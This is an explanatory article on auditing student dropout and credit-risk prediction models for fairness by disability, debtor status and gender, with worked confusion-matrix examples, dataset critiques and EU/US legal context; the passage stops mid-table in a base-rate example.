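# Auditing student and credit prediction models for fairness by disability, debt status and gender

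## What a fairness audit of a prediction model computes

A fairness audit of a prediction model compares how the model treats different groups of people. The auditor takes people whose outcomes are already known, counts the model's right and wrong predictions separately for each group, and judges whether the differences matter. Colleges use such models to predict which students will drop out, and lenders use them to predict which borrowers will default. Both usually use a tabular model, which works from a table with a row for each person and a column for each recorded fact, such as age, school grades, income or postcode. The auditor groups the rows by a column such as disability, debt status or gender. That column is called the sensitive attribute, whether or not the law protects it.

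### A college and a lender

Centennial College, a public college in Ontario, began using its Early Alert System in the 2022–2023 academic year. *This is not a data problem* (2024), an interview study at the college, describes scores that change each semester and a red category for students at high risk, who need the most support. In *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, McConvey, Das and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system's intake model from the college's own records and design documents. Their version uses 45 columns of data known when a student arrives to estimate the probability that the student will finish the programme in the time allowed. The 23% of students with the lowest probabilities are labelled "High Risk".

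*CredWise* (2026) describes a credit-risk model tested on 56,311 loans from 2018. The model flagged every loan whose predicted probability of default was at least 0.23. Of the 8,867 borrowers who defaulted, it flagged 5,749 and missed 3,118. It also flagged 16,342 borrowers who did not default, so only about 26% of the flagged borrowers defaulted.

The two models have the same parts, including an outcome, which is the column the model predicts. Every rate in an audit depends on how that outcome is defined. At Centennial, withdrawal, failure and transfer to another institution all count as "unsuccessful", so a student who left for a university of their choice is in the same class as one who failed. *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec, 2021) uses a simpler definition for a large American university, counting a student as a dropout if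 they do not return the following autumn.

The model returns a predicted probability for each row, and a decision threshold turns that into a decision. "Flagged" will always mean predicted to drop out or to default. A lender might use a threshold as low as 0.23, even though a borrower at that level will probably repay, because missing a defaulter costs more than refusing a good borrower. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) sets the first cost at four times the second. If a borrower's chance of default is *p*, approving them then costs 4*p* on average and refusing them costs 1 − *p*, so the lender should refuse whenever *p* is above 0.2. Centennial's threshold is instead set by a quota and would flag 23% of students in a good year or a bad one. Lenders also change their thresholds with the economy (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*,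 2020), but most audit figures hold for only one threshold.

### The steps in order

An audit first identifies the decision that the prediction informs and who is harmed when the prediction is wrong. The numbers computed later can't be interpreted without this information, because a false alarm that sends a student to an unneeded meeting looks the same in a table as one that denies a borrower a mortgage.

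The auditor next chooses which attributes and groups to examine. The available data limit this choice. The Centennial audit covers gender, age and residency, but could not cover disability because the researchers had no disability data. When an attribute has more than two groups, the auditor must also decide which groups to compare. McConvey and colleagues report the largest gap among the 21 possible pairs of seven age bands. The other common choice is to compare every group with one reference group.

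The auditor then sets aside held-out test data, rows that played no part in building the model, because a model can do much better on rows it has already seen than on new ones. Yu and colleagues trained their model for residential students on 79,182 people from earlier cohorts and tested it on the 14,275 who entered in autumn 2018. This matches how a college would use the model, with data on past students used to make predictions about new ones. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, a study of 168,550 records from an Ontario college, instead split the data at random: half for training, a quarter for adjusting the probabilities and choosing settings, and a quarter for testing. They added synthetic students to the training data to even out successes and failures but rightly left the test data unchanged, since precision and flag rates computed on a rebalanced test set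 would not describe the actual student body.

Outcome records can be incomplete or misleading even in held-out data. A lender normally learns whether someone repays only if it lent to them, so lenders often train credit models on accepted applicants and then use them to score everyone, as *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes. An audit that uses the same records cannot check whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and they are the people with the most reason to complain. Colleges have a similar but milder problem. If an adviser helps a flagged student and the student stays, the records count the flag as a false alarm, even if the student would have left without help.

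The auditor runs the model on the test rows and builds a confusion matrix for each group (a two-by-two table that counts predictions against outcomes). The auditor then computes the same rates from each matrix and subtracts or divides them to get the gaps between groups. Finally, the auditor judges whether each gap is larger than sampling error could produce, which kind of mistake accounts for it, and what standard it should meet. Some auditors use an existing standard, such as the American "four-fifths" rule of thumb for selection rates.

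### A worked example

In this invented example, a college tests its model on 1,000 students, 100 of whom have a recorded disability. Each column of counts is one group's confusion matrix.

| | No recorded disability (900) | Recorded disability (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped out, flagged | 126 | 18 |
| Dropped out, not flagged | 54 | 12 |
| Stayed, flagged | 72 | 14 |
| Stayed, not flagged | 648 | 56 |

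Of the 100 disabled students, 30 dropped out, a base rate of 30%. The model flagged 18 + 14 = 32, a flag rate of 32%. It flagged 18 of the 30 who dropped out, a true positive rate of 60%, and 14 of the 70 who stayed, a false positive rate of 20%. Of the 32 it flagged, 18 dropped out, a precision of 56.25%. The same divisions give the larger group's rates. Differences below are in percentage points, disabled students minus the others, and ratios divide the disabled students' rate by the others' rate.

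| Measure | No recorded disability | Recorded disability | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 30% | +10 | 1.50 |
| Flag rate | 22% | 32% | +10 | 1.45 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 60% | −10 | 0.86 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% | +10 | 2.00 |
| Precision | 63.64% | 56.25% | −7.39 | 0.88 |

Three of the model's gaps are ten points wide, but their ratios range from 0.86 to 2.00 because a ratio makes a gap between small rates look larger. Both measures are correct, but an auditor who reports only one chooses for the reader how large the gap looks. Pooled figures would have hidden the gaps. The false positive rate over all 1,000 students is 10.9%, close to the majority's 10% and well below the 20% for disabled students, because nine in ten students are not disabled. The rates for the small group are also less reliable. Moving a single dropout from "missed" to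 "flagged" changes that group's true positive rate by more than three points, compared with about half a point in the large group.

Four standards of fairness follow from these rates. Here, *Y* = 1 means that a student drops out, and *Ŷ* = 1 means that the model flags the student. *A* is the student's group, and *S* is the predicted probability.

- **Demographic parity** asks for equal flag rates: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A*) is the same in every group. Here it fails, 32% against 22%.
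- **Error-rate parity**, also known as equalized odds or separation, asks for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y*, *A*) is the same in every group, both for those who drop out and for those who stay. It fails on both counts. Many papers check only the true positive rate and call the result "equal opportunity".
- **Equal precision** (often "predictive parity") asks that a flag be equally reliable: P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A*) is the same in every group. It fails by about seven points.
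- **Calibration** asks that the probabilities mean what they say: P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A*) = *s* in every group.

To check the fourth, calibration, the auditor needs the model's original predictions, because the confusion matrices record only the flag and not the probability. Suppose the model gave 50 non-disabled students a probability near 0.6 and 30 of them dropped out. The actual rate, 60%, matches the prediction. If the model gave the same probability to ten disabled students and five dropped out, it overstates their risk at that level, though ten students are very few to base a conclusion on. The auditor repeats the comparison across the full range of probabilities. In *Predicting Early Dropout*, Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues (2021) stress that their dropout models are calibrated in this sense and produce probabilities where others produce "mere scores".

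The four standards generally conflict when base rates differ between groups. To equalize the error rates in the example, the model would have to flag 21 of the 30 disabled students who dropped out and 7 of the 70 who stayed. Precision for disabled students would then be 21 out of 28, or 75%, and the precision gap would open in the opposite direction.

Education researchers often also report ABROCA, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, a group's true and false positive rates both rise from 0 to 1, and plotting one against the other gives the group's ROC curve. ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves. A value of zero means that the model ranks students equally well in both groups.

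Overall accuracy is a poor measure for comparing groups because it doesn't distinguish between types of error. Makhlouf and colleagues construct a hiring example with eight women and eight men in which the model is right about five of each. It rejects three qualified women and accepts three unqualified men. The women would have reason to consider the model unfair, even though it is equally accurate for both groups.

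Definitions also differ in how they combine gaps. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) adds the two error-rate gaps, so its equalized-odds score runs from 0 to 2 and would be 0.20 for the college above. Reporting only the larger gap would give 0.10. The paper's example, with 54 male and 46 female students, gives the gap in predicted pass rates as 0.032, but the correct figure is 0.014. The published calculation counts the men wrongly predicted to fail instead of those wrongly predicted to pass, so it compares the men's actual pass rate with the women's predicted one.

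### Which error harms whom

A college's flag is meant to bring help, so the most harmful error is failing to flag a student who is struggling. Such a student "never lands on any advisor's list", as McConvey and colleagues write in *Fairness Theatre*. Wrongly flagging a student is less harmful, but it gives an adviser's slot to someone who did not need it, and the student may take the flag as a judgement that they do not belong. An auditor of such a system should therefore look hardest at the true positive rate, which is the share of actual dropouts that the model flags. In the example, the model missed 40% of disabled dropouts and 30% of other dropouts.

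In credit prediction, a false positive is a borrower who would have repaid but is flagged as a likely defaulter and denied the loan. For applicants, fairness therefore depends mainly on the false positive rate. Lenders worry more about missed defaults, because a default costs them more than the interest forgone by rejecting a good borrower. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) reports a study in which people without AI expertise devised fairness criteria for a credit model. Three of them chose, without prompting, to compare the rate at which good borrowers are predicted to be bad.

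A missed defaulter can be a problem for the borrower as well as the bank. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, point out that European consumer-credit rules treat the granting of a loan as the main danger to the customer, who may sink into debt, while the EU's AI Act focuses more on people shut out of credit. Two regulators could therefore object to different errors in the same pair of matrices, one to loans granted to people who default and the other to refusals of people who would have repaid.

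### What "positive" refers to

All of this depends on knowing which outcome a paper calls "positive", and papers differ. The positive outcome is a default in *CredWise*, approval in Chhun and colleagues, and a pass in Le Quy and colleagues. *Fairness Theatre* uses predicted success and advises readers who use the opposite convention to swap the positive and negative labels.

After the switch, a false positive is a student wrongly left unflagged instead of one wrongly flagged. The false positive rate under one convention is 1 minus the true positive rate under the other. For the disabled students above, a true positive rate of 60% becomes a false positive rate of 40%, and a false positive rate of 20% becomes a true positive rate of 80%. Differences between groups keep their size, but ratios change. The ratio of 2.00 for false positive rates becomes a ratio of 80/90, or 0.89, for true positive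 rates, with the same students. Precision cannot be converted this way, because precision for "success" is calculated over the unflagged students, a different set of people.

The Centennial audit gives a false positive rate of 32% for domestic women and 23% for domestic men but does not define the term. The published accuracy for domestic women, 0.84, shows that "positive" means predicted to succeed. About 73% of domestic women finish their programmes, and their false negative rate is 10%, so under this definition accuracy should be 0.73 × 0.90 + 0.27 × 0.68 = 0.84. If "positive" meant flagged, it would be 0.74. The model therefore expected 32% of the domestic women who did not finish to do so. This fits the abstract, which reports that the system over-flags men and under-identifies women. A reader who took "positive" to mean flagged would wrongly conclude that the system over-flags women.

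### Leaving the sensitive column out

Deleting the gender column, a common approach known as "fairness through unawareness", does not ensure that a model treats men and women alike, because other columns carry much of the same information. Chhun and colleagues mention postcode, type of telephone and spending habits as possible stand-ins for ethnic origin. In student records, first language and postcode can act as similar stand-ins. A model trained to predict an outcome will use them if they improve its predictions, even if no one intends it to.

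*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* reports a gap measured in a credit model that does not receive age as an input. Without any fairness correction, the model's true positive rates for the two age groups still differ by 0.127, more than any gap in the invented example.

Putting the sensitive column back into a model may change little. Yu and colleagues built dropout models with and without four columns (gender, first-generation status, minority status and financial need). Overall performance was the same, and fairness was only marginally better with the columns included. They conclude that including them is preferable, which seems a fair reading of their results, but a small effect at one university is a weak reason to include them elsewhere. Even if the model doesn't use the sensitive column, the auditor needs it, because building a confusion matrix for disabled students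 requires knowing which students are disabled. A college that deletes the column from its records can no longer do this check.

### Disparity, bias and discrimination

A fairness audit measures gaps, and Chhun and colleagues distinguish three terms for them, from the weakest claim to the strongest. A disparity is a systematic statistical difference between groups in a model's outputs or performance. A bias is a disparity that departs from a stated standard, often accuracy, and it can come from the data or the model. Discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable in the context under the law or an institution's own ethical policy.

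One suggested way to tell whether the data or the model produced a gap is to compare the gap in the model's outputs with the gap in actual outcomes. In the worked example, disabled students drop out ten percentage points more often than other students, and the model flags them ten percentage points more often. By this test, the model has reproduced a gap already in the records without enlarging it. However, the model is less accurate for disabled students, with an error rate of 26% compared with 14% for the others. One plausible reason is group size, since a model trained to keep its average error low gains more from getting 900 people right than from getting 100 right. A gap in outcomes can also be unfair even if the model did not create it. If disabled students drop out more because the college's buildings or courses don't meet their needs, the records already contain that unfairness.

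The matrices cannot establish whether any of this is discrimination. European insurance law gives an idea of how such judgements are made. Insurers there may not price by gender, but they may charge more for powerful engines, even if men tend to own them, because engine size bears directly on the risk. They may not price by height, which is little more than a proxy for gender. A college that flags more disabled students and then offers them tutoring may have a good defence for the higher flag rate, but a much weaker one for failing to flag 12 of the 30 who left. A lender with the same counts would instead need to defend refusing loans to the 14 people who would have repaid.

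## What the disability, debt and gender columns record

A confusion matrix for disabled students is only as meaningful as the column that marks who is disabled. Someone decided what counted as a disability or a debt, and someone entered the value on a particular date. Researchers who audit student models often use two public datasets, one Portuguese and one British, whose creators documented only some of these choices.

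### Two public student datasets

*Predicting Student Dropout and Academic Success* (Realinho, Machado and colleagues, 2022) describes 4,424 students who enrolled at the Polytechnic Institute of Portalegre, in eastern Portugal, between 2008/09 and 2018/19. The researchers classed each student by their status at the end of the course's normal length, which is four years for nursing and three for the other 16 degrees. By then 1,421 had dropped out, 794 were still enrolled and 2,209 had graduated. Anyone who changed course or institution counts as a dropout, and the researchers acknowledge that this gives much higher rates than counting only people who leave higher education without a degree. The base rate for dropout also depends on how an auditor treats the 794 students still enrolled. It is 32% if they count as students who stayed and 39% if the auditor removes them.

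Four of the columns matter most here.

| Column | Share coded 1 | Students coded 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Educational special needs | 1.2% | 51 |
| Debtor | 11.4% | 503 |
| Tuition fees up to date | 88.1% | about 3,896 |
| Gender (1 = male) | 35.2% | about 1,556 |

The head counts can be calculated from the published coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). For a yes/no column in which a share *p* of people are coded 1, the coefficient is √((1 − *p*)/*p*). The published value for special needs is 9.26, so *p* is 0.01153, or 51 students. The creators trained their own models on 80% of the data and tested them on 20%, according to the data's main download page, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Predict Students' Dropout and Academic Success* (2021). A random 20% test set would contain about ten of the 51 students.

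The gender column has two values, and its creators do not explain whether these record legal sex or the student's own description. Gender is also closely related to course. *Characteristics of national student populations* (Hauschildt, 2024) reports that across Europe women make up most students in health and welfare and at most a third in computing. At Portalegre about 70% of nursing and social service students graduated on time, against 8% in informatics engineering. Some of the difference between men's and women's outcomes there may therefore come from the courses they take.

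The British dataset, OULAD, comes from the Open University, a large distance-learning university. Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal (2017) released it in *Open University Learning Analytics dataset*, with 32,593 rows from 2013 and 2014, each covering one student on one run of a module. Dropping out here means withdrawing from a module, a much smaller step than leaving a degree at Portalegre. The researchers chose modules with a significant number of failing students, so the failure rates do not describe the university as a whole. The disability column records whether the student "has declared a disability". *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) audited models of students' assessment results on a test set drawn from OULAD, in which 327 students (about 8%) had declared a disability and 3,638 had not.

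Anonymisation may have changed the share of disabled students. Kuzilek and colleagues treated disability, gender, age, region, education and neighbourhood deprivation as details that could identify someone in combination. They required each combination left in the data to fit at least five records, and they mostly deleted the rows that failed instead of making their values less specific. This reduced the number of students by about 15%, from 38,239 to 32,593. The rule removes students with rare combinations, and a disabled student is more likely to have one. A comparison with 2015 records found no significant difference in the share of disabled students, but it covered only one of the seven modules.

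### What a disability flag leaves out

The share of disabled students is 1.2% in the Portuguese data and about 8% in the OULAD test set. Hauschildt reports that 19% of students across the European countries surveyed say a disability, functional limitation or health problem limits their studies. EUROSTUDENT, the programme that ran the survey, gives 21% when the question is about limits in daily life. These figures come from different countries and years, so they are not directly comparable. Still, Portalegre is unlikely to have had so few students with health problems that affected their studies. The column more plausibly marks students whom the college had formally registered as disabled.

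National counts support this reading. Portuguese institutions reported 1,644 students with special educational needs in 2017/18, according to the country's higher-education directorate, DGES, and 4,063 in 2023/24, according to DGEEC's *Inquérito às NEE nos Estabelecimentos de Ensino Superior* (2024). Health is unlikely to have changed that much in six years, so the rise more likely reflects changes in who declares and whom institutions register. Institutions also use different definitions. *Inclusive Education in Portuguese Higher Education*, a study of their official documents, found that some refer to physical or sensory impairments that put a student at an academic disadvantage, while others refer to any loss or anomaly of body function or structure.

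A "yes" in the disability column covers very different conditions. An earlier edition of the national survey, DGEEC's *Inquérito às Necessidades Especiais de Educação nos Estabelecimentos de Ensino Superior*, puts sickle-cell anaemia, a cerebral aneurysm, dwarfism and Down syndrome in one category, "other condition". In the European survey, 13% of students report a mental health problem, by far the most common type and one that other people usually cannot see. A model that relies on attendance might do badly for a student with recurrent depression and well for one who uses a wheelchair, and the average for "disabled students" could hide the difference.

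A "no" in the disability column is even harder to interpret. The Portuguese data have no missing values, so students the college never asked are presumably recorded as 0, just like students with no disability. Many people with serious health conditions also don't think of themselves as disabled. The organisers of a German student survey, described by the European Agency for Special Needs and Inclusive Education, left the word "disability" out of their questions for that reason. For the same reason, *How Does COVID-19 impact Students with Disabilities/Health Concerns?* (2020), an American study, combined students who identified as disabled with students who reported significant health concerns.

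Undeclared disability affects both sides of an audit's comparison. In the invented college of the previous section, the model caught 60% of dropouts with a recorded disability and 70% of the others. Suppose that 100 of the 900 "others" have an undeclared disability, and that the model also catches 60% of the dropouts among them. They account for 30 of the 180 dropouts in the larger group and 18 of the 126 correct flags. Among the remaining 800 students, the model catches 108 of 150 dropouts, or 72%. The audit therefore reports a gap of 10 points when the true gap is 12.

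That calculation assumes that students who declare a disability resemble those who do not, but the two groups may well differ. Some students declare because their condition is severe enough to need exam adjustments. Others get support after declaring that keeps them enrolled, while undeclared students struggle without it. The measured gap could therefore be too large or too small, and the auditor cannot tell which from a yes/no column.

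### Disability as an audit category

*AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) gives three reasons why comparing group rates works poorly for disability. Disability information is sensitive and often missing. An overall comparison can hide discrimination against a subgroup, such as people who take an online test with assistive technology, and there will rarely be enough data to test every subgroup. The method also cannot account for real differences between groups.

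An auditor usually presumes that gender should make no difference to a decision, but fair treatment of a disabled student often requires different treatment, such as extra time or a reduced course load. A reduced load appears in the records as few credits completed, which a dropout model may treat as a warning sign. The better remedy is to correct the column, for instance by counting credits against the load the student agreed to take, because equal flag rates would leave the error in place. The idea that disabled students genuinely differ from others is easy to misuse, though, since it could excuse almost any gap, including one that exists because the library has no lift.

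Like disability, gender and race are categories that combine people with little in common and depend on what people report about themselves. Disability differs mostly in degree, but also because people acquire disabilities, recover from them or have them intermittently. A student who enrols in good health and becomes ill in the second year has no correct value in a column with one entry per person. The audit is still worth doing, but a small gap for "disability" is weak evidence that the model works for disabled students, and a college with enough data should look at broad types of condition separately.

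### The timing of the debtor column

Kim, Yoo and Kim (2023), in *Why Do Students Drop Out?*, removed the still-enrolled students from the Portuguese data and found that 76% of debtors had dropped out, as had about 94% of students with late fees. An auditor should be suspicious of rates this high. Debt may drive students out, but the rates would look much the same if the college had recorded the debt after the student left.

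The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists socio-economic factors, which include the debtor and fee columns, among the information known at enrolment. The values in these two columns may not have been known then. Realinho and colleagues took admission details from the national entrance competition, but they took the debtor and fee columns from the college's own student records system and give no date for the values. The appendix to *Predicting Student Dropout and Academic Success* codes both columns only as yes or no, so a reader cannot tell what a debtor owes, or to whom.

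The college's fee rules make a later date more likely. Under the rules in force from 2012/13, published in Portugal's official gazette (Diário da República, 2012), students pay at least the first instalment when they enrol, and returning students must clear old debts first. A new student could hardly be behind on the day of enrolment, yet about 12% of the students in the data do not have their fees up to date. The later date is an inference from the rules, and "debtor" might cover other debts, since the college withheld certificates from anyone who owed it money of any kind.

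The same rules show how debt and dropout can produce each other:

- **Debt can end a student's studies.** Unpaid fees voided the year's academic work and suspended the student's enrolment.
- **Leaving can create the debt.** A student who cancelled after December still owed the whole year's fee. Someone who gave up in January and refused to pay for the rest of the year would become a debtor by leaving.
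- **Both can follow from something else**, such as illness or a lost job, and the debt may then be the first sign the college sees.

The dataset also counts students who transferred to another institution as dropouts. These students could escape the full charge, so the link between debt and "dropout" probably differs between them and students who left altogether. The earlier version of the rules, in the Instituto Politécnico de Portalegre's *Regulamento do Pagamento de Propinas* (2006), already voided academic work for non-payment and withheld marks. According to the Instituto Politécnico de Lisboa's *Despacho n.º 5111/2020* (2020), a national law of 2019 then made non-recognition of academic work the only penalty. A model trained on the older cohorts has therefore learned partly from penalties that no longer apply.

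Leakage occurs when a model uses information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of engineering students, found that its first models performed implausibly well because they used two administrative columns that staff had filled in after the outcome. The researchers removed both columns and rebuilt the models under a strict cut-off date. Leakage distorts fairness audits as well as accuracy scores. If dropping out creates the debt, the model will appear to identify dropouts with debts very reliably, and the auditor will report a gap that would disappear when the college ran the model on current students.

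### Adjusted estimates of the link between debt and dropout

*Causal-Privacy Audit Workflow for Synthetic and Distilled Data in Dropout Support* (Zheng, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly financial status is associated with dropout after adjusting for other differences between students. This estimate, from the original Portuguese data, is the benchmark for the paper's main aim, which is to test whether artificial copies of the data preserve such relationships.

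Zheng and colleagues used inverse probability weighting. To compare debtors with non-debtors, they first estimated each student's probability *e* of being a debtor from columns such as age, gender, course, previous qualification and parents' occupations. They then gave debtors a weight proportional to 1/*e* and non-debtors a weight proportional to 1/(1 − *e*). A debtor who resembles a typical non-debtor on those columns therefore counts for more, and the two groups become similar after weighting. The difference between their weighted dropout rates is the adjusted estimate. The researchers left out first- and second-semester results because money trouble can lower a student's marks, so adjusting for marks would remove part of the relationship they wanted to measure.

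| Status | Adjusted difference in dropout probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor | +34.3 points | 28.6 to 37.4 |
| Fees up to date | −57.2 points | −60.5 to −53.1 |
| Scholarship holder | −19.4 points | −23.0 to −16.5 |

Also adjusting for scholarships barely changed the first two figures, which became +32.5 and −55.1. Age, course and family background evidently do not account for most of the link between debt and dropout.

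Zheng and colleagues were careful about the timing of the columns they adjusted for, but their design assumes that financial status precedes dropout, and the dataset has no dates to confirm this. If some students became debtors because they left, weighting by age and course cannot correct for it. The researchers also calculated how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away the results, but this does not address reversed order. They describe the estimates as observational and warn that debtor and fee status may partly reflect college policy or circumstances missing from the data. The 34 points are best read as the strength of an association, so a college should not expect cancelling debts to cut dropout by that much.

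A college with its own records can rebuild the column as it stood on a fixed date, such as the end of October in the first year, and run the audit on that. An outside researcher with only the public data can at least run the audit with and without the two payment columns and report both results.

### Whether debtor status belongs in a fairness audit

One reason to audit by debt status is that it may be the best available sign of hardship. Students who fall behind on fees are likely to have less money than those who do not, and few student datasets record family income. Debt can also cut students off from help. Under the Portalegre rules of 2012, suspended students lost access to social support until they settled the debt. If a dropout model also misses these students, they lose a second route to assistance.

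Debt, by contrast, is a condition that people enter and leave, and it often bears directly on what the model predicts. This is clearest in lending, where existing debts and missed payments are ordinary evidence about whether someone can afford another loan. Demographic parity makes little sense here, because a lender that had to flag applicants with and without debt at equal rates would either refuse people who could repay or lend to people who could not. In a college, where a flag is meant to bring help, a good system may flag students with debt more often.

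The objection is strong against requiring equal flag rates but much weaker against measuring errors. Auditors can reasonably check whether a credit model wrongly flags many people who have old debts but would repay, or whether a dropout model misses students in financial trouble. They should also check whether the model misses students without debts, because one that relies heavily on the debtor column may overlook students who leave owing nothing, for example because their parents paid. The audit should therefore include debtor status as a circumstance to monitor, under a heading that does not suggest it has the same moral or legal standing as disability or gender.

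### Legal standing in the EU and the United States

The law treats the three attributes very differently.

| Attribute | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | Named in the Charter of Fundamental Rights; health data under the GDPR | Protected in colleges and in home lending; absent from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
| Debtor status | Not named; "property" in the Charter is the nearest ground | Not listed in either lending statute |
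| Gender | Named in the Charter as "sex"; ordinary personal data under the GDPR | Protected in colleges and in all lending |

Article 21 of the EU Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds that include sex, property and disability. A debtor could argue that "property" covers owing money, but the word more naturally refers to what a person owns, and the argument is largely untested. The Charter binds EU bodies, and national governments when they apply EU law. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, forbids lenders to discriminate on any Charter ground in access to consumer credit, but allows different terms where objective criteria justify them. It also requires lenders to assess an applicant's finances before lending, which in practice means looking at debts. So even if "property" did cover debtors, a lender could still take their debts into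 account.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. It does not list disability, but the public-assistance ground protects applicants whom a lender refuses because their income comes from disability benefits. The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, lists disability along with race, colour, religion, sex, family status and national origin. An audit of a mortgage model by disability therefore has a stronger basis in lending law than the same audit of a car-loan model. For colleges, the Americans with Disabilities Act and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act cover disability, and Title IX covers sex. Debtors have only narrow protection, such as the Bankruptcy Code's rule that student-loan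 programmes cannot turn people away because they have been bankrupt.

### Permission to collect and use the data

An auditor can have a duty to consider disability but no lawful access to data on it. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, treats information about a disability as health data, which organisations may process only under specific exceptions such as explicit consent. Processing data on gender or debts also requires a legal basis, but not one of these exceptions. The Consumer Credit Directive prohibits the use of health data in creditworthiness assessments, so a European lender that follows it will normally have no disability column in its application records.

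Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, including health data, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict and document access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Its education category covers admissions and the assessment of learning. Whether a dropout model falls within that category depends on how the college uses the predictions.

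The original wording also covers only providers, meaning those who develop a system or have it developed. A college that builds its own model may qualify, but one that buys a model is a deployer and does not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the permission into a new Article 4a and extending it to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk class. An auditor should work from the consolidated text in force on the day of the audit, since the 2024 wording may be out of date.

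In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. It makes exceptions for lenders testing their own compliance and for home loans, where lenders must request some of this information for monitoring. American colleges generally may not ask about disability before admission. After admission they may ask in confidence, but students need not answer.

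These rules help to explain why none of the standard public credit datasets has a disability column. The German and Taiwanese datasets that most fairness papers use record sex and age, and American mortgage disclosures record race, ethnicity, sex and age. The closest public source is the household survey of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank regulator, which covers both disability and the use of credit. It does not follow individual loans to repayment or default, so nobody can use it to compute a true positive rate. Any published claim about how a credit model treats disabled borrowers must therefore rest on private data, a proxy or a simulation.

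### Inferring a missing attribute

When auditors cannot observe an attribute they sometimes estimate it. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding or BISG, estimates race and ethnicity from a surname and an address. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used it to examine car lending, where lenders do not record race. For a person with surname *s* living in area *g*, the probability of belonging to group *r* is

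P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*),

where the sum runs over all groups *r′*. Census tables supply both ingredients. Suppose, in a simplified case with two groups, that 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's area. The odds go from 60:40 to 180:40, which gives a probability of 82% that the applicant is Black. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group. This fails where, for instance, families who share a surname and a background settle in the same district.

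An auditor then has to turn probabilities into group rates. One way is to assign everyone above a cut-off, such as 80%, to a group and drop the rest. The people who remain live disproportionately in segregated areas, and lenders may treat them differently from people in mixed areas. Wrong assignments can also make the gap between groups look smaller. If two groups of equal size have true flag rates of 30% and 20%, and the method puts a random fifth of each in the other group, the measured rates become 28% and 22%, a gap of six points instead of ten.

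The alternative is to keep everyone and weight each person by their probability of belonging to the group. This gives the right flag rate only if, among people with the same surname and area, being flagged does not depend on race. If Black applicants are flagged more often than white neighbours with the same surname, the weighted method counts some of the Black applicants' flags toward the white group and understates the gap. This error comes from the method rather than chance, so a larger sample does not remove it.

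Gender is easier to infer because first names often indicate it, though the method fails for unisex names and for names missing from the reference list, which are often foreign. Disability has no comparable proxy, since surnames are almost unrelated to it and an address is weak evidence about any one person. Benefit payments or requests for exam adjustments would identify some disabled people, but mainly those already known to an institution, so the estimate would miss the same people as the declared flag. Inferring disability would not avoid the legal problem in Europe either. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which reveal sensitive information indirectly get the same protection as data which state it, so a lender that infers disability from benefit payments is probably processing health data. An alternative is a voluntary, confidential survey, kept separate from the decision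 and linked to the model's predictions only for the audit. It is slower and will miss people who decline to answer, but it lets respondents describe themselves.

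## When groups have different outcome rates

Even if the debtor column were complete and accurate, an audit would be hard to interpret because debtors drop out more often than other students. When two groups have different base rates, a model that raises some false alarms cannot have the same precision, true positive rate and false positive rate in both. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds however the developer trained the model.

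### The link between base rates and error rates

Take a group of *N* students with base rate *p*. Then *Np* of them drop out, and the model correctly flags a share of these equal to its true positive rate (TPR). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so each correct flag comes with (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) students who stay gives the false positive rate (FPR):

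FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × TPR

The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of dropping out, the number of students who leave for each one who stays. A college can change it by helping students, but the model's developer can't. The factor (1 − precision)/precision is the number of wrong flags per correct flag, which is 0.25 when precision is 80%. TPR matters because a model that finds more dropouts also issues more flags, and at a given precision a fixed share of those flags will be wrong.

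If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different odds of the outcome, their false positive rates must differ in the same ratio as those odds.

### Debtors and other students

In the Portuguese data, about 62% of debtors and 28% of other students dropped out. Both rates are estimates from published figures, because the 76% dropout rate that Kim and colleagues found for debtors excludes students who were still enrolled. If debtors were still enrolled at the same rate as students in general (18%), then 76% of the remaining 82% dropped out, which is 62% of all debtors, or about 312 of 503. That leaves 1,109 dropouts among the 3,921 students without debts, or 28%.

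Now suppose a model has a precision of 80% and a true positive rate of 75% in both groups. The counts below are rounded.

| | 1,000 debtors | 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped out | 620 | 280 |
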